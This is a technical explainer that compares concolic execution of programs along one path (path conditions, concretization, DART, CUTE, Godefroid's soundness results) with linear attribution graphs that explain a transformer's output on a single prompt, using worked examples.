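# Concolic execution along one path compared with linearized attribution graphs for a single prompt

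## Programs, transformers and the reason for comparing them

Concolic execution is a technique for testing software. An engineer runs a program on one actual input, and a tool that follows the run derives formulas for the program's variables and the conditions on the input under which those formulas hold. An attribution graph is a way of explaining a language model's output. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, holds certain internal quantities at their values from that run, and obtains a graph of linear effects leading from the words of the prompt to the word the model produced.

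Concolic execution builds on an idea from the software engineering of the 1970s, running programs on symbols. Attribution graphs belong to mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of that field, describes its aim as analysing the internal representations and mechanisms of transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to explain how they convert inputs into outputs. Both techniques start from a single run and produce a statement that is exact for that run, but it is difficult to know what can be concluded from that statement about any other input.

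### Running a program on numbers and on symbols

A variable is a named place that holds a value while a program runs. King (1976), in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, used a small procedure that adds three numbers, A, B and C, in a roundabout way:

```
X = A + B
Y = B + C
Z = X + Y - B
```

With A = 1, B = 3 and C = 5, X becomes 4, Y becomes 8 and Z becomes 9. This is an ordinary run, or concrete execution, and it shows the program's result only for these three inputs.

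Now supply symbols in place of numbers. Let the inputs be a, b and c, each standing for any integer. X becomes a + b, Y becomes b + c, and Z becomes a + b + c, because the extra b cancels. These formulas are symbolic expressions: they state a program variable as a function of the inputs. One symbolic run has established that the program adds correctly for every choice of three integers, which no quantity of ordinary test runs could do. (King assumed integers of unlimited size and so left aside the overflow that occurs on real machines.)

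The formula matches the run exactly. Substituting 1, 3 and 5 into a + b + c gives 9, as the run did. King called this property commutativity, meaning that substituting numbers and then executing gives the same result as executing on symbols and then substituting.

The adding program always does the same three things in the same order. Most programs don't. A branch is a point where the program tests a condition and continues one way or the other, and the sequence of outcomes from start to finish is the execution path. King's second example has a branch. It raises X to the power Y, and in modern notation it reads:

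```
Z = 1
J = 1
while Y >= J:
    Z = Z * X
    J = J + 1
```

With X = 5 and Y = 2, the test `Y >= J` succeeds for J = 1 and J = 2 and fails for J = 3, so the program multiplies twice and finishes with Z = 25. Following the same path with the symbols x and y gives Z the values 1, x and x·x in turn. The three tests become y ≥ 1, y ≥ 2 and not y ≥ 3, and 2 is the only integer that meets all of them. The run on (5, 2) therefore gives a formula, Z = x·x, and the condition under which it holds, y = 2.

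The formula x·x covers every value of one input but only one value of the other. The formula doesn't show this, so a reader who saw only "Z = x·x" might conclude that the program squares numbers. Only the tests show which inputs the formula covers. Their conjunction is the path condition, the set of conditions an input must meet for the program to take a given path.

King observed that one symbolic run covers all executions if control flow doesn't depend on the inputs. Otherwise each path is a separate case. The power program has a path for every positive value of Y, so it has infinitely many. The number of paths is usually exponential in the number of branches in the code, according to the review article *Symbolic Execution For Software Testing*. Concolic execution follows the path of an actual run and builds the formulas alongside. A testing tool can then change one of the collected conditions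 and solve for an input that leads down a different path. In *CUTE* (2005), Sen, Marinov and Agha derive "concolic" from "cooperative concrete and symbolic execution".

### What happens inside a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The division can look arbitrary. For example, the name "Ralph" is typically one token after a space and two, "R" and "alph", otherwise (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The models in that paper had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

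The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each token position has its own residual stream, which starts as this vector. Every layer adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues think of it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

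Layers alternate between two kinds. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. ReLU, the simplest common nonlinear function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU unit therefore acts like a small branch, with one rule for positive inputs and another for the rest.

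Attention layers move information from one position to another. Each contains several heads that operate in parallel. For each position a head computes a query vector from the stream, and for each position it may read from, a key vector. The dot product of query and key is a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. These weights are the attention pattern. The head also computes a value vector for each position, adds the values up in proportion to the weights, and writes the result into the stream. Up to a scaling constant inside the softmax, with x for the matrix of stream vectors and the four W matrices for weights that the model learned in training:

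```
A      = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)
h(x)_i = W_O W_V (sum over j of A_ij x_j)
```

The first line, called the QK circuit, contains only the query and key matrices, and the second, called the OV circuit, contains the output and value matrices. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes the QK circuit as determining where the model attends and the OV circuit as determining what information it transfers.

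A defect that Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer models shows that how strongly a head reads from a word is separate from what it copies from that word. Suppose a single head helps the model complete "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". In both cases the head reads from "keep", and what it copies depends only on "keep". The word doing the reading, "in" or "at", can affect only how strongly the head reads. The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

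The remaining piece is normalization. Each time a layer reads a vector from the residual stream, the model first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by a measure of their spread, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Elhage and colleagues point out that every step except the division is a fixed linear operation plus a constant. The divisor, called the normalization denominator, depends on the vector itself, so (1, −1) and (10, −10) become identical after the division. The same contribution to the stream therefore counts for less when the other contributions are large.

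### One run, with its decisions held fixed

Suppose an attention head reads from two earlier positions, with weights 0.9 and 0.1 on some prompt. Its output, before the head's output matrix is applied, is 0.9·v₁ + 0.1·v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the two value vectors. This is linear in the value vectors if the weights are constants. Elhage and colleagues justify treating them as constants with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. In the models they studied, which had no MLP layers, the next-token scores in the second run are a linear function of the prompt's tokens if normalization is set aside.

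In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to complete language models. They freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values on the prompt being studied, and they replace the MLP layers with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce the MLP layers' outputs. The direct effects of the model's features on each other are then linear for that prompt, and the attribution graph records them.

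Both methods take one run, hold fixed what was decided during it, and reason exactly about the computation that remains. In the power program, the loop count is fixed at two, which leaves x·x. In the transformer, the fixed parts are where each head reads and how much each layer rescales its input, which leaves mostly multiplication by constants and addition.

The resemblance is limited in at least two ways. First, a branch goes one way or the other, so many inputs can share exactly the same path, whereas an attention weight can take any value between 0 and 1 and shifts a little with almost any change of wording. Second, x appeared in the power program's formula but in none of its tests, which is why the result held for all x. A transformer has no input like this. Queries, keys and values all come from the same residual stream, so changing a word can alter both what a head copies and which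 positions it reads from.

If we replace the first word in the example with another whose value vector is w, the formula with frozen weights predicts 0.9·w + 0.1·v₂. The real model computes a new key for the new word, which might change the weights to 0.4 and 0.6 and the output to 0.4·w + 0.6·v₂. In that case the formula, though exact on the original prompt, is badly wrong on this one, and as with x·x, we couldn't tell that from the formula alone.

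### For which other inputs is the result true?

Concolic execution specifies which inputs its analysis covers. *DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005) describes the conditions collected along a run as representing a class of inputs, namely all those that drive the program down the same path. Someone with a new input can check it against these conditions before running anything. If the input satisfies them, the formulas from the original run apply. If it doesn't, the formulas may still give the right number, but the analysis no longer supports them. Practical tools fall somewhat short of this ideal, and Sen and colleagues write that inputs which meet the collected constraints would "(likely)" take the same path. Even so, one can find out where the stated boundary is wrong.

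Attribution graphs have no counterpart to the path condition in concolic execution, which specifies the inputs that follow the same path. In the leading example of *Circuit Tracing*, the model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows three main routes, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote the right initial letter in the right place. The graph doesn't show whether it would also describe, with its weights unchanged, the model's work on an organisation with a different name or one more word in its title, so it doesn't by itself establish how the model forms acronyms in general.

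Ameisen and colleagues present a graph as a description of the steps behind one output on one prompt. They liken the model from which they derive it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near a chosen point and departs from it further away. The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't specify how near an input must be for the approximation to hold. They test their graphs mainly by altering features inside the model and checking whether the effects agree with the graph, and they also study feature-to-feature weights that are the same for every prompt. Neither method provides a condition for checking whether a graph also applies to a second prompt. *CodeCircuit* (2026), a later paper that uses the graphs to judge whether code written by a language model is correct, still defines them as a decomposition of the computation "for a specific input prompt".

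An explanation of one output doesn't need to cover other cases if that output is all anyone cares about, as it may be after an accident. More often, people examine one case because they hope to learn how the model behaves in others, and then an explanation is hard to use if they don't know which other cases it covers.

Two searches, one of the web and one of research preprints, found no existing comparison of the two methods. Elhage and colleagues liken their work to reconstructing source code from a compiled binary, but that is a looser analogy. The closest work is *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which applies concolic testing directly to small transformer classifiers. It uses a version of attention written so that a constraint solver can process it, and searches for inputs that flip the classifier's decision. This shows that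 path conditions for transformers can be studied in practice, at least at small scale, although the paper's purpose is to find failures, not to mark out where an explanation holds. The mapping between path conditions and the frozen quantities of an attribution graph is therefore this reference's own, built from the two literatures, and rests only on the arguments and experiments that support it.

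## Path conditions and concretization in concolic execution

DART, the tool that Godefroid and colleagues published in 2005, tests C programs by running them repeatedly, and it uses the conditions from each run to choose the input for the next. Their first example, in simplified notation, is a function h with an error that random testing will almost never find:

```
def f(x):
    return 2 * x

def h(x, y):
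    if x != y:                 # first test
        if f(x) == x + 10:     # second test
            abort()
```

The call to `abort()` stops the program with an error. A run reaches it only if x is 10 and y is not 10. A tester who picks x at random from the 32-bit integers has one chance in about 4.3 billion of picking 10.

### A directed search, run by run

During a run, DART keeps two stores. The concrete store holds the number in each variable. The symbolic store holds a symbolic expression for each variable that depends on the inputs, and DART uses the number for other variables. An assignment updates both stores. At a branch, DART evaluates the test on the concrete store to find out which way the program goes, and on the symbolic store to get a condition on the inputs. It records that condition if the test succeeded, or its negation if the test failed.

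For the first run DART picked x = 269167349 and y = 889801541 at random.

| Point in the run | Concrete | Symbolic | Condition recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 269167349 and 889801541 | x and y | none |
| Test `x != y` | true | x ≠ y | x ≠ y |
| `f(x)` returns | 538334698 | 2·x | none |
| Test `f(x) == x + 10` | 538334698 against 269167359, so false | 2·x = x + 10 | 2·x ≠ x + 10 |

DART traces the run into f and so records the returned number as 2·x. The path condition of this run is "x ≠ y and 2·x ≠ x + 10". To reach a new path, DART keeps x ≠ y, negates 2·x ≠ x + 10, and passes the result to a constraint solver, a program that looks for numbers satisfying a set of formulas. The equation 2·x = x + 10 has one solution, x = 10. The old value of y still differs from x, so DART keeps it. The second run, on x = 10 and y = 889801541, takes the branch that contains the error.

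Inputs with x = y take the function's one remaining path. The three path conditions are "x = y", "x ≠ y and x ≠ 10" and "x ≠ y and x = 10", and every pair of integers satisfies exactly one of them. Three runs, one for each condition, would therefore cover every path through the function.

A search can also show that an error is unreachable. In another of the paper's examples, the program copies y into a variable z, tests whether x equals z, and if so tests whether y equals x + 10 before aborting. The first run, with x = 123456 and y = 654321, fails the first test and gives the condition x ≠ y. DART negates this condition, and the solver returns x = 0 and y = 0. The second run passes the first test and fails the second, which gives the condition "x = y and y ≠ x + 10". Negating the last part gives "x = y and y = x + 10", which has no solution. DART has no other branch to try, so it stops after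 two runs and reports that it has covered all the paths, which means no input can trigger the abort.

### Sound and complete path conditions

Such a verdict is only as reliable as the path conditions behind it. *Higher-Order Test Generation* (Godefroid, 2011) distinguishes soundness from completeness in path conditions. A path condition is sound if every input that satisfies it follows the path, and complete if every input that follows the path satisfies it.

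The first run through h follows a path whose exact condition is "x ≠ y and x ≠ 10". The shorter condition "x ≠ 10" is complete, since every input on the path meets it, but unsound, since the input (5, 5) also meets it and takes a different path. The condition "x = 7 and y = 8" is sound but badly incomplete. Someone who relies on an unsound condition will apply the results of a run to inputs they don't cover, while relying on an incomplete one will exclude inputs they do cover.

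*A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) also uses "sound" and "complete", but for a whole analysis and with nearly the opposite meanings. In the survey, a sound analysis misses no dangerous input, and a complete one raises no false alarms.

Godefroid adapts a theorem from the DART paper. If the tool's path conditions are sound and complete, and the solver is too, meaning that it finds an input whenever one exists and never reports one when none does, then a directed search exercises every feasible path of the program exactly once. A path is feasible if some input follows it. Each path condition is then satisfied by exactly the inputs that follow its path, so the search neither skips a path nor repeats one. If a statement hasn't run by the end of the search, no input can make it run.

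The theorem assumes a sequential, deterministic program that always terminates. It doesn't guarantee that the search terminates, because a loop whose length depends on an unbounded input has infinitely many paths, as in King's power program. Godefroid adds that in practice neither the path conditions nor the solving is usually sound and complete. The main reason is that real programs contain operations the solver can't reason about.

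### Copying a value from the run

DART's solver handled linear arithmetic, meaning sums of inputs with constant coefficients. If a program multiplies two inputs x and y, the product falls outside that theory, so DART replaces it with its value from the current run, a step called concretization. With x = 3 and y = 5, it stores 15. CUTE, the tool by Sen and colleagues, replaces only one of the two factors and stores 3·y, which is linear in y and correct as long as x is 3. Freezing an attention pattern is the same kind of step, since it fixes the attention weights at their computed values and keeps the value vectors as variables.

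Multiplication is a mild case. Godefroid and colleagues estimate that C code makes a call to the operating system or a library about once every ten lines, and a tool often has no source code for the function on the other side of the call. Godefroid's later paper uses a hash function, which scrambles its input into a number in such a way that nobody can easily work back from the number to the input:

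```
def foo(x, y):
    if x == hash(y):       # first test
        if y == 10:        # second test
            error()
```

Suppose the first run has x = 567 and y = 42, and hash(42) is 567. The run passes the first test and fails the second. The solver can't reason about `hash(y)`, so the tool replaces it with 567 and records "x = 567 and y ≠ 10".

Both parts are true of this run, but the condition is unsound as a description of the path. The input x = 567 and y = 11 satisfies the condition but fails the first test, unless hash(11) is also 567. The condition is also incomplete, because x could be the hash of some other y, and the program would take the same path with x different from 567.

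When the tool negates the last part of the path condition, the solver gets "x = 567 and y = 10" and returns those values, which should lead to the error. But in one of Godefroid's examples hash(10) is 66, so the new run compares 567 with 66, fails the first test and never reaches the second. This is a divergence, a run that takes a different path from the one its path condition predicted.

The value 567 was correct because y was 42, but the tool didn't record that dependence on y. The recorded condition "x = 567" looks like an ordinary test on x, and nothing marks 567 as a value copied from the run.

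In Godefroid's solution, whenever the tool concretizes an expression, it adds a constraint to the path condition that fixes every input in that expression at its current value. The run now yields "y = 42 and x = 567 and y ≠ 10". Negating the last part requires y to be both 42 and 10, so the solver finds no solution and the divergence no longer occurs. Godefroid proves that path conditions built this way are always sound, provided that the tool detects every place where its reasoning is imprecise.

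The repaired condition also rules out the new test, because the only input that satisfies it is the one the tool started from, x = 567 and y = 42. If the hash function's value is known only at 42, no other input is certain to follow this path, so a sound condition has to exclude all the others.

Sometimes the repair rules out a test input that would have worked. If the first check in the program is changed to `x != hash(y)` and the run starts with x = 33 and y = 42, the sound condition is "y = 42 and x ≠ 567 and y ≠ 10". Negating the last part again gives a condition with no solution, because y can't be both 42 and 10. Without the repair, the tool solves "x ≠ 567 and y = 10", picks something like x = 33 and y = 10, and very probably finds the error, since hash(10) is unlikely to be 33. Godefroid calls this a "good divergence", although the run takes the path that the tool was aiming for.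 Guessing with the unsound condition is reasonable because a tester can quickly check the guess by running the program.

The second drawback is practical, and Godefroid thinks it may be the more important. Unsound concretization is easy to build because the tool only has to handle the instructions it supports and can ignore the rest. For sound concretization, the tool must detect everything it doesn't support, including every input and output of every outside function the program calls.

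A tool can add fewer conditions by delaying concretization. Suppose a program sets x to `hash(y)`, never tests x, and then tests whether y is 10. Fixing y at 42 when the hash is computed would rule out the branch where y is 10, even though that test doesn't involve the hash. Godefroid suggests fixing y only if a later test uses the copied value. The path condition stays sound, but the symbolic store still has 567 for x, which is wrong for any y with a different hash. This doesn't matter to a tester who only wants to reach branches, but anyone who wants to use the formula for x on a second input has to restore the condition y = 42. Since an attribution graph is mostly formulas, the difference between keeping the path right and keeping the values right matters a good deal for the comparison.

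S²E, a tool that Baldoni and colleagues describe, uses a different compromise. When it passes fixed arguments to an outside function, it records their values as soft conditions. If a soft condition later makes a branch unreachable, S²E backtracks and tries other arguments.

### Keeping the unknown function as a symbol

Godefroid's own proposal avoids copying. The tool represents the hash function by a symbol h, called an uninterpreted function because the solver assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. The tool also records every input-output pair it observes from the real function. These pairs are called samples.

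In the earlier `foo` example, a run with x = 33 and y = 42 fails the first test. The tool records x ≠ h(y) and stores the sample h(42) = 567. Negating the condition gives x = h(y).

An ordinary solver could now choose any function for h. For example, it could set h(0) to 0 and return x = 0 and y = 0, which is useless if the real hash of 0 is something else. Godefroid therefore asks for a solution that works for every function h that agrees with the samples. The solution is a strategy of picking any y and then setting x to h(y). The sample gives y = 42 and x = 567.

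The second run, on these numbers, passes the first test and fails the second, with the condition "x = h(y) and y ≠ 10". After negation the question is:

```
for every h, are there x and y such that
    h(42) = 567   implies   x = h(y) and y = 10 ?
```

The strategy is to set y to 10 and x to h(10). No earlier run has computed h(10), so the tool makes a third run with y = 10 and x still at 567 to get its value, which is 66. The fourth run, with x = 66 and y = 10, reaches the error that the first two treatments missed.

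The condition from the second run, "x = h(y) and y ≠ 10", is sound, as Godefroid proves for all conditions built this way. In this example it is also complete, since it repeats both of the program's tests. Checking a new input against it requires computing the hash, whereas checking the repaired condition only requires comparing two numbers.

Samples supply the values a strategy needs, and they can also make an otherwise unsolvable formula solvable. The formula f(x) = f(y) + 1 has no solution that works for every f, because f might always return zero. With the samples f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, x = 1 and y = 0 is a solution. Godefroid also shows that his method can produce any test that sound concretization can, assuming ideal solvers for both. It can't always match unsound concretization, which sometimes succeeds by luck.

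Godefroid recommends the method only for particular functions that a user names. Opening a 45-kilobyte file in Excel under symbolic execution meant following nearly a billion machine instructions, many of which the tool couldn't handle. Some functions, such as those that allocate memory or return random numbers, can return different results for the same arguments. He applies the method to a parser that recognizes keywords by their hashes. If the tool has seen that "while" hashes to 52 and a later branch needs that value, it can supply the word. In preliminary experiments on a simple parser, a partial version of the method got through the keyword stage, whereas the ordinary approach did no better than random inputs.

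### Why tools check the path actually taken

Path conditions for large programs may therefore be unsound, so tools check whether the next run follows the predicted path. DART gives each run a list of the branch outcomes that the solver's input should produce and compares each one with the actual outcome. At the first mismatch, it abandons that search and restarts from a random input. CUTE does the same and prints "Prediction Failed".

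An example from the DART paper illustrates this check. The program first tests whether x·x·x is positive. On the "yes" branch it aborts if x is positive and y is 10, and on the "no" branch it aborts if x is positive and y is 20. The second abort is unreachable because a positive x has a positive cube. DART can't express the cube, so it records no condition for the first test. If the first random x is negative, the run takes the "no" branch, and DART then solves for x > 0 and y = 20. The new run takes the "yes" branch instead, and DART detects the mismatch. It then restarts and finds the reachable abort with high probability.

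DART also keeps flags that record whether it has ever had to fall back on a concrete value for a non-linear expression or an input-dependent memory address. It reports that it has covered all paths only if this has never happened. Its error reports don't depend on these flags, because DART reports an error only after a real run has hit it.

In their experiments with CUTE, Sen and colleagues found that runs almost always followed the predicted path. Baldoni and colleagues' survey cites divergence rates above 60% for SAGE, a tool that Microsoft has run on its own applications since 2008. The gap is not very surprising, because CUTE was run on small units of C code and SAGE on whole applications. The survey also cites an empirical study that traced divergences mainly to external calls, exceptions, conversions between number types, and memory addresses that depend on the input.

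A path condition can lack a requirement that the result depends on even without concretization. Sen and colleagues give a program that stores 0 at the address p and 1 at the address q, and then tests whether the value at p is 1. The test succeeds only if p and q are the same address. But the program never compares p with q, so CUTE has no test from which to collect the condition p ≠ q when the addresses differ.

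The check can show that one prediction failed, but not that every similar prediction would fail. In an example from the survey, an outside function silently replaces x with its absolute value before the program tests whether x is negative. The tool records x ≥ 0, tries x = −1, and sees the same branch as before, as it would for any negative x. The check also covers only inputs that somebody runs. That is enough for testing, which involves running the program anyway, but it doesn't help someone who wants to learn about a new input without running it.

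### Too many paths

Even with perfect path conditions, a program may have too many paths to run them all. In his slides for the 2011 paper, Godefroid uses a program that reads four characters, compares them in turn with "b", "a", "d" and "!", and adds one to a counter for each match. It crashes if the counter reaches four. The input "good" fails all four comparisons, so its path condition has four parts. Negating each part separately yields "bood", "gaod", "godd" and "goo!", each of which matches "bad!" in one character. Four independent tests make 16 paths, and each additional independent test doubles the number.

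Along any one path, the counter in this program is a constant (zero for the input "good") with no symbolic expression, so the final test on it adds nothing to the path condition. The counter still depends on the input, but only through which branches the program takes, and only the path condition reflects this dependence.

Godefroid and colleagues measured how the number of runs grows with the number of input messages, using a 400-line implementation of a security protocol in which two parties authenticate each other. DART needed 5 runs to cover every path with one message, 85 with two, and 6,260 with three. With four messages, it found a known attack on the protocol after 328,459 runs and 18 minutes.

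Some tools respond by covering less. CUTE, for example, stops collecting conditions after a set number of branches. SAGE negates many conditions from a single run to get as many new tests as possible from each slow execution. Other tools reuse work through function summaries, which store a function's path conditions so that the tool needn't derive them again on every path that calls the function.

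Concretization also saves work, most visibly in memory access. Suppose a program reads `a[j]`, where j comes from the input. The tool can split the path into one case for each possible j, or it can write a single formula of the form "if j = 0 then this value, otherwise that one". Both are exact, but both become unmanageable if j could point anywhere in memory. The tool can also fix j at its value in the run, which leaves one simple path and loses all the others. Mayhem, a tool that Baldoni and colleagues describe, fixes every address the program writes to, and keeps an address it reads from symbolic only if the range of possible addresses is small, for instance no more than 1,024. Reading from a computed address is the closest thing in ordinary code to what an attention head does, since the head also computes where to read from its input.

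### Concretization in current tools

Concretization is still standard practice. *Zorya* (2025), a tool for Go programs, keeps its symbolic state consistent with each run it follows and fixes symbolic values to concrete ones when the program uses them to access memory. According to the paper, the tool is "boundedly complete", and this and similar shortcuts can cause it to miss feasible paths or include spurious ones.

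Much recent work tries to concretize fewer values. One way is to replace an outside function's code with a formula that models it. *ColorGo* (2025) uses handwritten models of important C standard library functions. Its model of the function that searches a string for a character returns an expression that includes the comparisons the search would have made, which preserves the conditions inside the function.

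*ATLANTIS* (2025), a system for finding software vulnerabilities, detects which functions need a model by comparing runs on different inputs. In the hash example, one run would record "x = 567" and a run with a different y would record "x = 66". An expression in the inputs would be the same in both runs, so a constant that changes between them indicates a copied value. The change could also come from random behavior in the program, so ATLANTIS runs one of the two inputs twice and compares those runs as well. A language model then drafts the missing function models. The test for copied values is interesting beyond software testing because it needs only a few runs and no knowledge of how the function works internally.

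In Python, the problem comes up at nearly every library call. Chen, Hong and Yu (2026), in *ConcoLixir*, describe Python tools that wrap each input in an object carrying both its number and its symbolic expression. Many library functions accept the object but return an ordinary value, so the expression is lost and later branches that depend on the value produce no conditions for the solver. ConcoLixir asks a language model for concrete inputs that might get past the obstacle, instead of trying to recover the expression. It does this once before the search begins and again whenever the solver fails or the search stops reaching new lines. The tool then executes each suggested input in an ordinary concolic run and collects its conditions from that run, not from the language model.

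On three groups of test programs, this raised average line coverage by 8.6, 15.1 and 17.0 percentage points over the same tool without a language model. The whole evaluation cost $1.63 in fees. Three of the programs the team designed did worse because the suggested inputs changed the order of the search. These figures measure how much code the tool reached, not whether its path conditions are sound.

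Chen and colleagues contrast their design with ConcoLLMic, which replaces the symbolic engine with language-model agents. One agent reads the trace of a run and writes the path condition, partly in plain English, and another looks for an input that satisfies it. The tool can work on any programming language and doesn't have to discard expressions that a solver can't parse. But the path condition is a language model's summary of the run, so Godefroid's proofs of soundness, which depend on building the condition test by test, don't apply to it.

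## The linear attribution graph of a single prompt

In their March 2025 paper, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values from the run, which leaves only the MLP layers nonlinear. Freezing the MLP outputs too would make the whole computation linear, but it would hide what those layers compute, so Ameisen and colleagues replace them with a network that is easier to interpret.

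### A substitute for the MLP layers

An earlier tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns to reconstruct a vector inside the model from a few features out of a large set. It doesn't explain how an MLP layer turns its input features into its output features, because the effect runs through many neurons and its size changes from prompt to prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that could activate a later feature on one prompt. We still wouldn't know whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether Polish surnames always do.

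They trained a transcoder for each MLP layer. From the layer's input x, it computes:

```
z     = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec
```

Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc) and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec). The dot product of the encoder vector with x, plus a constant, sets how strongly the feature fires, and the feature adds its decoder vector, scaled by that strength, to the output. Training penalizes both errors and total activation, so only a few features fire on any token.

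One feature's effect on a later feature at the same position is the earlier feature's activation on this prompt multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt. If the effect passes through an attention head, Dunefsky and colleagues also multiply by the head's attention weight from the run, which they hold fixed. To build a graph, they start from a chosen feature, find the earlier features that contribute most to it, and repeat this for each of those.

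Using transcoders instead of autoencoders doesn't seem to reduce quality much. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features of each kind without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends circuit tracing to an image generator, compared the two in six settings and found that transcoders were as accurate as autoencoders or slightly more accurate at the same sparsity.

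Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer, as before, but write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

```
a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))
ŷ(l) = sum over k ≤ l of W_dec(k→l) a(k)
```

Here a(l) holds the activations of the features that read at layer l, and ŷ(l) is the reconstructed MLP output. JumpReLU takes a feature's pre-activation and returns it unchanged if it exceeds a threshold, or zero otherwise. With a threshold of 1, a pre-activation of 1.1 gives 1.1 and a pre-activation of 0.9 gives 0.

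Graphs are shorter when each transcoder feature can write to many layers. In a model with one transcoder per layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each turning on the next. A cross-layer transcoder combined them into features at layer 1. But cross-layer transcoders are much larger. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for a 2-billion-parameter model takes about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100, and that training one with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 3,844 hours.

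### From a rough copy to an exact one

The replacement model uses the transcoder's reconstructions in place of the MLP outputs and computes attention as usual. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token, and its average normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The replacement model built from it predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test set contained only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a transcoder with 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

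These figures are from March 2025. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on its own prompts for a different task, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't measure progress.

One reason for the low agreement is that errors compound. A small error in one layer changes the input to the next, whose features then read vectors unlike those they saw in training. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. It contains the same transcoder features and three fixed ingredients from the original model's run:

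- the attention pattern of every head;
- the denominator of every normalization step;
- an error term for every layer and token position, equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction.

If an MLP layer wrote (1.0, 2.0) at some position and the transcoder produced (0.9, 2.3), the error term is (0.1, −0.3). The local replacement model adds this vector as a constant, so the next layer receives exactly what it received in the original run. The same holds at every layer, so all activations and the final scores match the original model's on that prompt.

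The local replacement model reproduces the original model's scores exactly by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the features are good. If a transcoder always returned zero, the error terms would equal the full MLP outputs and the local replacement model would still reproduce every score, although the features would explain nothing.

### What an edge measures

The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms, and the likely next tokens. Each active feature has a separate node for every position at which it fires. An edge from a source s to a target t is the source's direct contribution to the target:

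```
A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)
```

Here a_s is the source feature's activation, and w(s→t) is a virtual weight, the amount the target's pre-activation would rise if the source's activation rose by 1 and the frozen quantities stayed fixed. Token and error nodes have no activation, so their edges use the vector each node adds to the residual stream.

For a cross-layer feature, the virtual weight adds up the contributions of all the layers that the feature writes to before the target reads:

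```
w(s→t) = sum over l from l_s to l_t − 1 of
             dec_s(l)ᵀ · J(l→l_t) · enc_t
```

Here dec_s(l) is the source's decoder vector for layer l and enc_t is the target's encoder vector. J is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that relates changes in the stream at the source's position to changes at the target's position. Ameisen and colleagues compute it with stop-gradients, which treat the attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs as constants when taking derivatives. They include the MLP outputs because the graph already represents effects through MLP layers as separate nodes, and an edge should include only what reaches the target without passing through another node.

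With these constants in place, the Jacobian J is the sum of the contributions of all paths from source to target. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which multiplies by the identity matrix, or moves to another position through an attention head, which multiplies by the attention weight and the head's OV matrix. A path's contribution is the product of these factors.

A small example shows how the parts combine. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and the target feature T has the encoder vector (1, 2). Three nodes feed it:

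- Feature P, at the same position, is active at 3 and has the decoder vector (2, 2).
- Feature Q, at an earlier position, is active at 5 and has the decoder vector (2, 0). One head reads this position with attention weight 0.8, and its OV matrix swaps the two numbers, so the vector arrives as 0.8 · (0, 2).
- An error node at T's position adds (−4, 0).

The normalization step before T divides the stream by its root mean square. T's stream is 3·(2, 2) + 5·0.8·(0, 2) + (−4, 0) = (2, 14), which has a root mean square of 10. To keep the sum short, we assume that nothing else rescales the vectors.

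| Source | Virtual weight | Activation | Edge to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2·1 + 2·2) / 10 = 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Q | 0.8 · (0·1 + 2·2) / 10 = 0.32 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Error node | none | none | (−4·1 + 0·2) / 10 = −0.4 |

The edges sum to 3.0, which matches the value read directly from the stream, (2·1 + 14·2) / 10. In the full graph, every feature's pre-activation is likewise the sum of its incoming edges, plus a constant if the encoder has one. The only nonlinear step left in the local replacement model is JumpReLU, which compares the pre-activation with the feature's threshold.

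One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges, so the computation required grows in proportion to the number of active features.

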